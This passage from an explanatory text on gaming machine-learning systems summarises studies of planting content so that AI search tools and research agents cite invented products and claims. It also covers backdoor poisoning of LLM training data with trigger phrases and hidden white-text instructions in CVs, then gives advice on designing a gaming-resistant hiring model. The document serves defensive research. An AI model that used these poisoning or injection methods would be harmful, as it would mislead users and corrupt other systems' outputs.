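*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses pages that keep their original facts but present them in a form that models are more likely to use. Its system, GEO Defender, first reorders the retrieved pages with a ranking model trained to place the original version of a page above its rewritten version. It then gives the answering model written advice on which sources to trust. Another model compiled this advice from earlier successes and failures.

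The researchers tested GEO Defender on 616 cases, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. Without a defence, five recent models used the rewritten page as a source in an average of 50.3 percent of their answers. GEO Defender reduced this to 6.2 percent, including on types of rewriting that were not in its training data. The 50.3 percent must include some answers that would have used the page without any rewriting, so it overstates the effect of the rewriting.

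Li and colleagues measured the harm to honest pages by how much the answers still used them, as a percentage of their use before any page was rewritten. This figure averaged 87.8 percent without a defence and 94.1 percent with GEO Defender, so honest pages recovered about half of what they had lost. On GPT-5.5, however, it fell from 89.7 percent without a defence to 86.7 percent with GEO Defender. Simply warning GPT-5.5 about manipulation lowered it much further, to 71.7 percent, and 36 percent of answers still used the rewritten page.

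Nobody had rewritten the honest pages in this test, but many honest owners hire consultants or use AI to improve their writing. GEO Defender learned to demote rewritten pages whatever the owner's purpose, so it might demote theirs too. Yu and colleagues did check for this problem, and their detector flagged only 1.7 percent of listings rewritten for fluency or style.

None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the defence, a limitation that the TrustRank test shared.

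### Thirteen words and a research agent

A research agent breaks a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. These agents often find the same discussion threads however someone words the question, which can weaken the protection that consulting many sources should give against being fooled. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined what would happen if somebody added a comment to one of those threads.

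Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents, all using GPT-4o mini. For each agent and topic, they identified the publicly editable page that the agent retrieved most often. Without posting anything false on the web, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to that page's snippet, the short extract that accompanies a search result. In one case, an agent recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin, Texas, citing a real Reddit page.

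An agent named the invention only if a search had returned the altered snippet. The overall rate is therefore

$$\Pr[\text{named}] = \Pr[\text{returned}] \times \Pr[\text{named} \mid \text{returned}]$$

| Agent | Search returned the page | Report named the invention, if returned | Report named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

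The abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of generated reports, but that range applies only to runs in which the search returned the page. The share of all reports was 22 to 37 percent.

A snippet is normally only about 25 words long, so the addition made up a third of what the agent read from that page. The researchers therefore also tried adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering up to three threads per topic. The invention then appeared in the reports from 30 to 53 percent of the runs that returned an altered thread. Results also varied by subject. With the short addition, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance company in 45 to 100 percent of the runs that returned the page, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent.

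Zhang and colleagues examined three kinds of defence:

- Blocking Reddit, Wikipedia and six similar sites stops any attack that uses them. It also removes honest advice, and the agent did not search for replacements. The measured loss of quality was tiny, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, though the researchers doubt that the scale captures what readers lose.
- Filters for unnatural text were little better than guessing. The planted text was more fluent than real comments, so a filter that removed odd-sounding text would tend to keep the advertisement and discard the people.
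- Comparing finished reports did not help either. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

The simulation assumed that the comment would survive moderation and appear in the search snippet. It also gave the attacker an advantage, because the researchers chose each page from the agent's own search records. A real attacker would have to guess the page from ordinary searches. On 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, the invented compound appeared in only 10 percent of reports.

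Commercial agents may behave differently. Sites with user-written content made up 12 percent of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited for the 176 questions, and 0.4 percent of those that OpenAI Deep Research cited. A survey, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), cites research suggesting that newer agents check claims against other pages, which often weakens the effect of a single planted page. Planting coordinated entries in the results of every search is much more effective but also much harder.

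### A hot-dog champion and a cactus protocol

Tests on live products include moderation, indexing and other factors that a simulation leaves out. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a post on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that did not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, as The News International reported in *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. This shows that a single page can be enough to get AI tools to repeat a false claim. But Germain tried only one claim, on a subject nobody else had written about, so his test cannot show how often the trick works.

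Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded which sites the tools cited. They then used ordinary accounts to post articles on nine frequently cited sites that accepted new authors. One article described an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol". Each article contained made-up names or numbers so the researchers could recognise its influence. For a week, they asked every tool the same five questions per topic each day.

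Eight of the ten tools cited the invented protocol within the week. Search Engine Journal, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, gave figures for the four tools that mainly search the English-language web:

| Tool | Answers that linked to a planted post | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 6% |
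| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 10% |

These counts begin on the day each tool first cited a post, which raises the rates. ChatGPT's 7 citations are 35 percent of 20 answers, but 20 percent of the 35 questions it received during the week. The citation rates also don't measure how often the tools presented the planted details as true. Perplexity linked to the posts in more than a third of its answers but repeated none of those details.

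The tools cited planted posts on the other two topics much less often. One topic was whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, which many people had already discussed, and the other was an invented keyboard. Of the four English-language tools, only Perplexity cited the posts about programmers, in 11 percent of its answers, and none cited the posts about the keyboard. Across all ten tools and three topics, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to a planted post.

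Competition from existing pages might explain the result for programmers, but the keyboard and the protocol were both invented. The topics also differed in the type of question, so the test cannot isolate the reason. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, at least one tool gave a citation or a planted detail for nine of them. Obscure topics are therefore often vulnerable, though by a lenient standard that requires success with only one of ten tools.

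Where the researchers posted mattered more than how many posts they published. For little-known holiday destinations, one article on a site that the tools often cited had more effect than 20 posts on a site they seldom cited. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations within a week. Germain also posted on his own site, but a working journalist's site may already have been linked to by other sites and indexed by search engines.

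Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and one AI tool cited one of them within the hour. A single purchase can't show how reliable such services are. The price was less than the roughly $19 that a typical fake review cost an Amazon seller.

### Who asks about things that do not exist?

Successfully planting an answer on an invented topic is weak evidence that the same method would work on popular questions, where manipulation would be most profitable. Hardly anyone asks which technology reporter eats the most hot dogs, so a planted answer to that question reaches few people. A planted answer about the best headphones could reach many more, but it would have to compete with thousands of other pages.

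Some ordinary questions resemble the invented ones. A shopper who sees an advertisement for an unfamiliar supplement may ask a chatbot whether it works. If the seller planted nearly everything written about it, the chatbot has little else to draw on. The same is true of a new local business or a company with a newly invented name.

The experiments also did not measure whether people believed the recommendations or bought the products. To estimate the effect on ordinary use, researchers would need to sample real questions, including popular ones, and plant text about real competing products. That could mislead customers, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept their false recommendations off the web.

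### Poisoning the training data

It can be hard to tell whether a false claim reached a model through search or training. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin disease called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that several chatbots were treating the disease as real within weeks. That speed suggests they found the studies through search, since developers usually take months to train and release a model. Later answers could have come from search or training, especially after some peer-reviewed papers cited the fake studies.

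Experiments that control the training data avoid this uncertainty. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document contained an unusual trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

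The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would have meant planting more than 5,000 documents to attack the largest model.

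Making a model produce gibberish on cue would be useful for sabotage, but a seller wants the model to recommend a product, which is probably harder. The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so nothing else in the training data contradicted them, whereas training data contains many honest documents about a well-known brand. The study also did not establish whether the result holds for the much larger models that companies sell, or whether the gibberish would persist after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

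An earlier experiment came closer to what a seller wants. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted text that favoured one product or factual claim over another. The bias remained measurable after the models had been trained as chatbots, but the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried smaller shares only with a different attack, which made models produce gibberish and survived the chatbot training even at 0.001 percent. Their study doesn't show how little planted text would be enough to make a model favour a product.

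In both studies, the researchers put the documents directly into the training data. An outsider would have to publish them where a developer collects text, and the documents would have to survive the removal of duplicates and low-quality pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined the collection step. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures later. By then, some of the domain names have expired and anyone can buy them. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular collections. They did not replace any images with harmful ones. They advised the lists' maintainers to publish a digital fingerprint of each image so that developers can detect a later substitution.

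## Building a machine learning system that will be gamed

Suppose a company that runs call centres gets 10,000 job applications a year and wants a machine learning model to rank them. Recruiters will read the top 1,000 and hire 200 people. The company trains the model on past employees' applications and the ratings supervisors gave their work after six months. Like the designers described so far, the company has to deal with people gaming its system. Most of the published advice on this comes from people who fight spam, phishing and computer intrusion. The company cannot copy all of that advice, because job applicants have every right to apply, whereas spammers have no right to anyone's inbox.

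### Who gains, and what they control

Before building anything, the company should list who gains from the model's output and which signals they control. boyd recommends asking how someone could corrupt the data, who would do it and why. The Integrity Institute's *The design of Payments can contribute to harms like Money Laundering* does this for one product feature, sorting the likely abuses of online payments into categories such as stolen credentials and illegal payments. A list for the hiring model might look like this:

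| Who | What they gain | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | An interview | The wording of their CVs, their answers, who sits their online test |
| Recruitment agencies | A fee for each person hired | The CVs of hundreds of applicants |
| Employees who recommend friends | A referral bonus | Recommendations |
| Supervisors | A reputation for running a good team | The ratings that the model learns from |

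If some supervisors rate all their staff highly, a hiring model trained on those ratings learns to favor whatever those staff have in common. Recruitment agencies may be a bigger problem than individual applicants, because an agency that submits 300 CVs can compare the ones that led to interviews with the ones that did not, while an applicant sees only one result.

### Attacks that people would really use

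A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that much research on fooling machine learning models assumed an unrealistic threat model. In well over 50 papers, the attacker was given a random input, usually a picture, and could change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, but found no convincing example.

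Perhaps the most common example in these papers was the altered stop sign that a driverless car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs down. Similarly, people who illegally stream a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, since their viewers don't mind.

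They recommend specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, as well as who moves first and whether the contest repeats. For example, a job applicant wants an interview, so other model errors don't help her. She cannot see inside the model, but she can read the job advertisement. She can submit any CV that a recruiter would believe, however different it is from her old one. The company moves first whenever it updates the model, and agencies can then adapt over many rounds of hiring.

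*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument, that real attackers seldom use gradients to design their attacks, as researchers often do. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would affect a model's output. Calculating it exactly requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. In slides on the work, Apruzzese (2023) reported finding no evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, of real attacks that used gradients. Real attackers mostly guess, and some phishing pages, for instance, print a company's name in capitals instead of its usual lower-case logo.

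The absence of a type of attack from an incident database is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because victims may never learn how an attacker designed an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for software that detects network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it and adds no new search. Other evidence fits the finding. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as real and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. And in the product-ranking experiments described earlier, ordinary persuasive sentences worked better than strings computed from a model's parameters.

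A company that uses a model to screen job applicants should first guard against tricks that take little effort. Applicants may copy the job advertisement into their CVs, hide instructions in white text in case a language model processes the file, or have a friend sit the online test. The company can remove hidden text before the file reaches the model and count the files that contained it.

### Choosing signals by what they cost to fake

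Designers usually choose the signals that best predicted the outcome in past data. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook engineers fighting spam and fake accounts also considered how hard each signal would be for an attacker to change. For example, a spammer can easily reword a message but needs a network of other people's computers to disguise where it came from.

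Suppose 30 percent of the call centre's applicants would do the job well. The company is considering four signals, each of which an applicant either has or lacks:

| Signal | Good applicants who have it | Other applicants who have it | Share of the rest who would fake it | Good applicants among those with the signal, before faking | After faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV matches the words of the job advertisement | 80% | 30% | 90% | 53% | 31% |
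| High score on an online test taken at home | 70% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| Past employer confirms two years in a similar job | 50% | 20% | 10% | 52% | 46% |
| Good result on a supervised practice call | 70% | 15% | 5% | 67% | 61% |

Suppose 1,000 applicants take the online test, of whom 300 are good and 700 are not. Before anyone cheats, 210 of the good applicants and 140 of the others score highly, so 60 percent of high scorers are good. If half of the low scorers in each group then get help, another 45 good applicants and 280 others score highly, and only 38 percent of high scorers (255 of 675) are good.

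Once applicants start faking, a confirmed job history works better than the test, although the test looks better on past data alone. The CV match ends up at 31 percent, hardly better than choosing at random. The calculation assumes that good applicants fake as readily as others. If only the others cheated on the test, the share of good applicants among high scorers would fall to 33 percent. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can also improve predictions when it is easier for the people a designer wants to select.

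The best evidence for choosing signals this way is the Kenyan phone experiment, where a rule that accounted for how hard each signal was to fake beat an ordinary rule once people were told the rules. Estimating how many people will fake each signal is hard, because past applications don't show this and survey guesses were unreliable in Kenya. The company could instead pay a few dozen people to raise their scores and record the time and money they spend. It should be especially wary of answers that nobody checks. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to report 16 percent fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

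The supervised call is the best of the four signals, but if each one costs $30, testing all 10,000 applicants would cost $300,000. The company could use the online test to choose 1,000 people and give only them the supervised call, for $30,000. About 380 of the 1,000 would be good, which is more than enough to fill 200 jobs. A supervised call also takes honest applicants' time, and those with jobs or young children may find it hardest to attend.

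### Testing with people who know the defence

Suppose the company builds a filter for fabricated CVs and tests it on 500 examples that its staff wrote beforehand. A good result would be weak evidence that the filter will work after release. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. After release, the attacker moves second, since agencies can study the filter's results and write CVs unlike any the company used to build or test it.

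In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and design their attacks to beat it. The company could do this in four steps:

1. Give the testers the full description of the filter and the ranking model, along with 100 applications that the model ranked low.
2. Pay them for each application they get into the top 1,000 without making a recruiter suspicious.
3. Record what each success cost in time and money.
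4. Repair the system, tell the testers what changed, and let them try again.

Researchers have regularly broken published defences this way, often soon after publication, according to Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

They also describe a warning sign they call "hardness inversion", in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. Testers who know the filter can always copy the tricks of testers who don't, so if they do worse, they have not tried hard enough or the test has a fault. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes running the attack code that came with one defence. The model classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly, but nearly 100 percent of a sample of images that the code had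 supposedly made harder. The attack was not testing the defence, since it made the model more accurate.

The company does not need to stop every attack. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) call protection against an all-powerful attacker unattainable and argue that security should raise the attacker's costs. Suppose an interview is worth $200 to a weak applicant. If testers can get one for $20 of effort, the filter has failed. If a repair raises the cost to $300, most weak applicants have no reason to try, but an agency that reuses the trick for 50 clients pays only $6 per client.

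### Red teams and bug bounties

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to attack its own system. Its members can look for weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a test plan, such as an employee who sells recommendations. They can also combine tricks to see whether recruiters notice. The company can use a red team while it is still designing the system, as boyd recommended.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a weakness. It also gives them a private way to report faults, which boyd found missing in 2017. The terms should give written permission for testing, because researchers have warned that probing a company's working system might break American law.

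A bounty for reporting a weakness works poorly when exploiting the weakness earns more. If an agency earns $2,000 for each person it places and a trick gets 50 extra people hired, the agency makes an extra $100,000. It is unlikely to give that up for a $5,000 reward. Bounties therefore mainly attract people who were not going to exploit the weakness on a large scale.

Red teams are small and work for a limited time, so they can miss problems that appear only when thousands of people respond, such as applicants gradually copying the CVs of those who got hired. A red team's successful attack doesn't show that anyone else would bother, so the company should rank the findings by how much an applicant or agency would gain from each. For ranking systems, the case for both methods rests more on reasoning than on measured reductions in gaming.

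### Keeping data from people with nothing to gain

The model's original training data came from people who applied before it existed, so they had no reason to game it, though they may have polished their CVs for recruiters. Once the model is in use, every new application may be a response to it. The company should keep the old data separate from the new. It could also ask current employees to retake the online test, telling them the result won't affect them. Neither source is perfect, because the old applications will go out of date and current employees are all people the company chose to hire.

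The company also needs to know how the people it rejects would have done. It could fill 100 of its 1,000 shortlist places at random from all applicants and give the people chosen the same supervised call. About 30 of them would be good, compared with 38 if the online test had filled those places, so the shortlist would have about eight fewer good candidates. The results would show whether a signal still predicts performance, but not what applicants would have written without the model, because even the randomly chosen applicants had a reason to game the system.

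This helps to interpret drift, a change in the data or in the relationship between signals and outcomes. Suppose the share of CVs that match the advertisement rises from 45 to 80 percent. Applicants may be copying its words, or a clearer advertisement may be attracting better candidates. If a match no longer predicts a good practice call in the random group, copying is the more likely explanation. Other changes can look like gaming. Stein and colleagues found that changes to Facebook's own interface could break a model by altering what a signal meant, and a new drop-down menu on the application form might do the same.

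Facebook also tested its penalties by withholding them from a small "holdout" group of flagged users and comparing that group with the rest. If a rule had labelled friend requests as unwanted, for example, engineers could check whether recipients really rejected the holdout group's requests. Suppose the hiring filter flags 376 applications as fabricated. The company withholds the penalty from 38 of them, chosen at random, and investigates each one thoroughly. If 20 turn out to be honest, about half of all the flags are probably wrong, though with so few cases the true share could easily be anywhere from 37 to 68 percent.

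### Facebook's cycle of detection and mutation

By March 2011, Facebook's Immune System was checking 25 billion actions a day. Stein and colleagues divide the contest with attackers into four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Facebook's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Nobody has noticed the attack yet | Shorten |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed it and is preparing a response | Shorten |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Lengthen |
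| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it | Lengthen |

In one case, phishers used hijacked accounts to send the victims' friends messages with predictable subject lines. Facebook filtered messages by their wording, so the phishers disguised the text with punctuation, formatting codes and images. Facebook then used recipients' reports, the senders' internet addresses and the unusual formatting itself to detect the messages. The phishers had to use networks of hijacked computers to disguise their addresses, and Stein and colleagues say this particular attack ended.

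Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding its response. A suspected phisher could still see his own messages, but the intended victims could not. It lengthened the Mutate phase by relying on signals that were hard for attackers to change. To shorten the first two phases, it used user reports and software that engineers could update without restarting it. Because attackers also sent false reports, Facebook tracked how reliable each reporter had been and limited how often one person could report.

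Stein and colleagues would accept a higher error rate in exchange for speed. They preferred a 2 percent false-positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1 percent rate tomorrow, on one affecting 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. This makes sense for phishing, which spreads from each hijacked account to others. Fabricated CVs don't spread this way, so the hiring company can usually take a few days to check before rejecting anybody.

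The account is useful because the engineers ran the system and describe how attackers responded, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system worked. The Next Web's *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second* reported Facebook's claim that spam had fallen below 4 percent of messages, but Facebook had no independent way to count the spam it missed.

### Demotion, removal or silence

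Facebook matched its responses to the cause of a problem. It deleted fake accounts but returned hijacked ones to their owners. Some real users were a nuisance without meaning to be, for instance by sending friend requests to many strangers, and Facebook explained to them how to use the site. The hiring company can make similar distinctions:

- If an applicant does not exist, the company should remove the application.
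- If someone has copied the advertisement into a CV, the company can ignore the matching words and rank the rest. This takes away the advantage without punishing a person who may only have followed common advice.
- If an agency repeatedly submits invented job histories, the company can demote its candidates until it has checked them, or stop working with the agency.

Demotion limits the damage from a mistake, because a demoted applicant with an otherwise strong application may still reach the shortlist. Removal is easier to explain and to appeal against, but a cheat learns at once that the trick has failed. As a compromise, the company can delay its decisions. If it sends them all on the last day of the month, an agency can learn from 12 rounds of results a year instead of testing a new CV every day.

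Facebook could hide a phisher's messages without telling him because he had no legitimate interest in having them delivered. But if the company silently rejects an honest applicant as a cheat, the applicant cannot correct the mistake. Secrecy may also be unlawful. Björkegren and colleagues point out that European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The company can explain which qualities and signals count, and wait before revealing exactly which trick it caught. Hiding the whole rule can also make the company's decisions worse, as the models of retraining and secrecy showed.

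### Cutting off the money

A designer can also make gaming less profitable without detecting each attempt. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied how email spammers got paid. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, followed the links, and made more than 100 purchases of goods such as medicines, software and imitation watches. They worked out which companies handled each site's domain name, web hosting and card payments.

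They measured the harm to a spammer's business as the cost of replacing a lost resource plus the income lost in the meantime. Suppose a shop that advertises through spam takes $10,000 a day. If it loses a domain name, it can buy another for about $1 and be back online in ten minutes, losing about $70 in sales. If its bank closes its account, it needs at least five days to find another bank and loses at least $50,000 in sales. Banks also often held back 10 percent of such a shop's income for 90 days or more to cover refunds. After 90 days, the bank would be holding another $90,000, which the shop may never recover.

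Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This made banks a promising target, but the researchers had not yet seen anyone try closing the sellers' accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years while brand owners and card companies tried this. Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Online pharmacies suffered less, partly because the campaign against them was less careful, but some closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

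Customers do not always follow a seller to a new payment method. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examines the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal and similar services, customers who had paid that way were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. These studies compare outcomes before and after a disruption, without random assignment, so other changes could explain part of the decline.

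Sellers adapted to this too. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment companies that tried to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) had warned that closing the accounts would not end spam, because much of it did not sell anything directly.

The hiring company controls the $2,000 fee it pays agencies. It could pay half when someone starts and the rest after six months of satisfactory work. An agency that places a weak candidate with a fabricated CV would then usually earn only $1,000, and the company wouldn't have to prove that the CV was false to withhold the rest. But honest agencies would also have to wait six months for half their fee, and some might avoid candidates who seem risky, such as people returning to work after an illness.

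### Honest applicants and appeals

As with the detector for persuasive product listings, even a low error rate can affect many honest people. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 applications are fabricated, and the filter catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags 180 fabricated applications and 196 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged applications are honest.

The company has to decide how much worse it is to reject an honest applicant than to let a fabricated application through to the next stage. If $p$ is the probability that a flagged application is fabricated, and a wrongful rejection does $k$ times as much harm, rejection is justified only when

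$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 5$, automatic rejection requires a probability above 83 percent. The probability after a flag from this filter is only 48 percent, so a recruiter should check flagged candidates rather than have them rejected automatically. Catching weak candidates now is also less urgent because the supervised call will expose many of them later.

People should also be able to appeal. If 60 percent of the honest applicants and 20 percent of the cheats appealed, the company would receive about 154 appeals a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take a recruiter about 39 hours. Some cheats will lie in their appeals, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from a past employer. The reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision. The company should use successful appeals to correct the filter, but it cannot use them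 to estimate the filter's error rate, because many people who are wrongly rejected never appeal.

Google also offers a second review after a manual action. In 2026, ICML had a person check every flagged peer review, even though false flags were very unlikely. The hiring company has weaker evidence against its applicants, so it has more reason to check.

Some people who break a rule are themselves victims. Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* describes spammers who persuaded people to paste malicious code into their own browsers, which then posted spam from their accounts. Facebook showed these people a series of screens that explained what had happened. An applicant may not know that an agency added false experience to her CV. The company she applied to could send her a copy of what it received and let her correct it before deciding.

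Penalties that act through payments can also harm honest people. Some researchers proposed that card companies automatically refuse payments to banks known to serve spammers, and Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* noted that this raised civil liberties concerns. A bank that serves spammers may also have honest customers, just as an agency the hiring company bans may represent honest applicants. The company could let those applicants apply again directly.

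### Can a small company afford this?

Much of this advice seems to favor large companies. Facebook's system took three years to develop, according to The Next Web, and the Australian broadcaster SBS reported that a team of 30 people oversaw it. Stein and colleagues considered user reports and knowledge of patterns across the whole network to be Facebook's two main advantages over attackers. An employer with 300 applications a year has neither advantage, and if its filter flagged 11 applications, it would learn almost nothing from a holdout group of one.

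But a small employer may not need most of these measures. At three minutes each, a recruiter could read all 300 applications in 15 hours, and agencies have little reason to study a rule that decides only six jobs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that designers can often deal with likely attacks through cheaper changes to the surrounding system. This employer could list who would gain from gaming the system, give finalists a supervised practice call and delay part of the agency's fee.

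Small companies can also share the work. During the campaign against counterfeit sellers, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, set up a portal where any member could report a site. The coalition, its contractors and the card companies then traced the seller's account and handled the complaint. Employers could similarly share evidence about agencies that invent job histories, if accused agencies can respond.

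Small employers can also share costs by buying a ranking model from a specialist, but a shared model is more rewarding to game. If 1,000 employers use the same model, an agency that learns to game it can use the trick on all of them. The supplier then faces as much gaming as a large company would, and its customers depend on it to test the model against people who know how it works.
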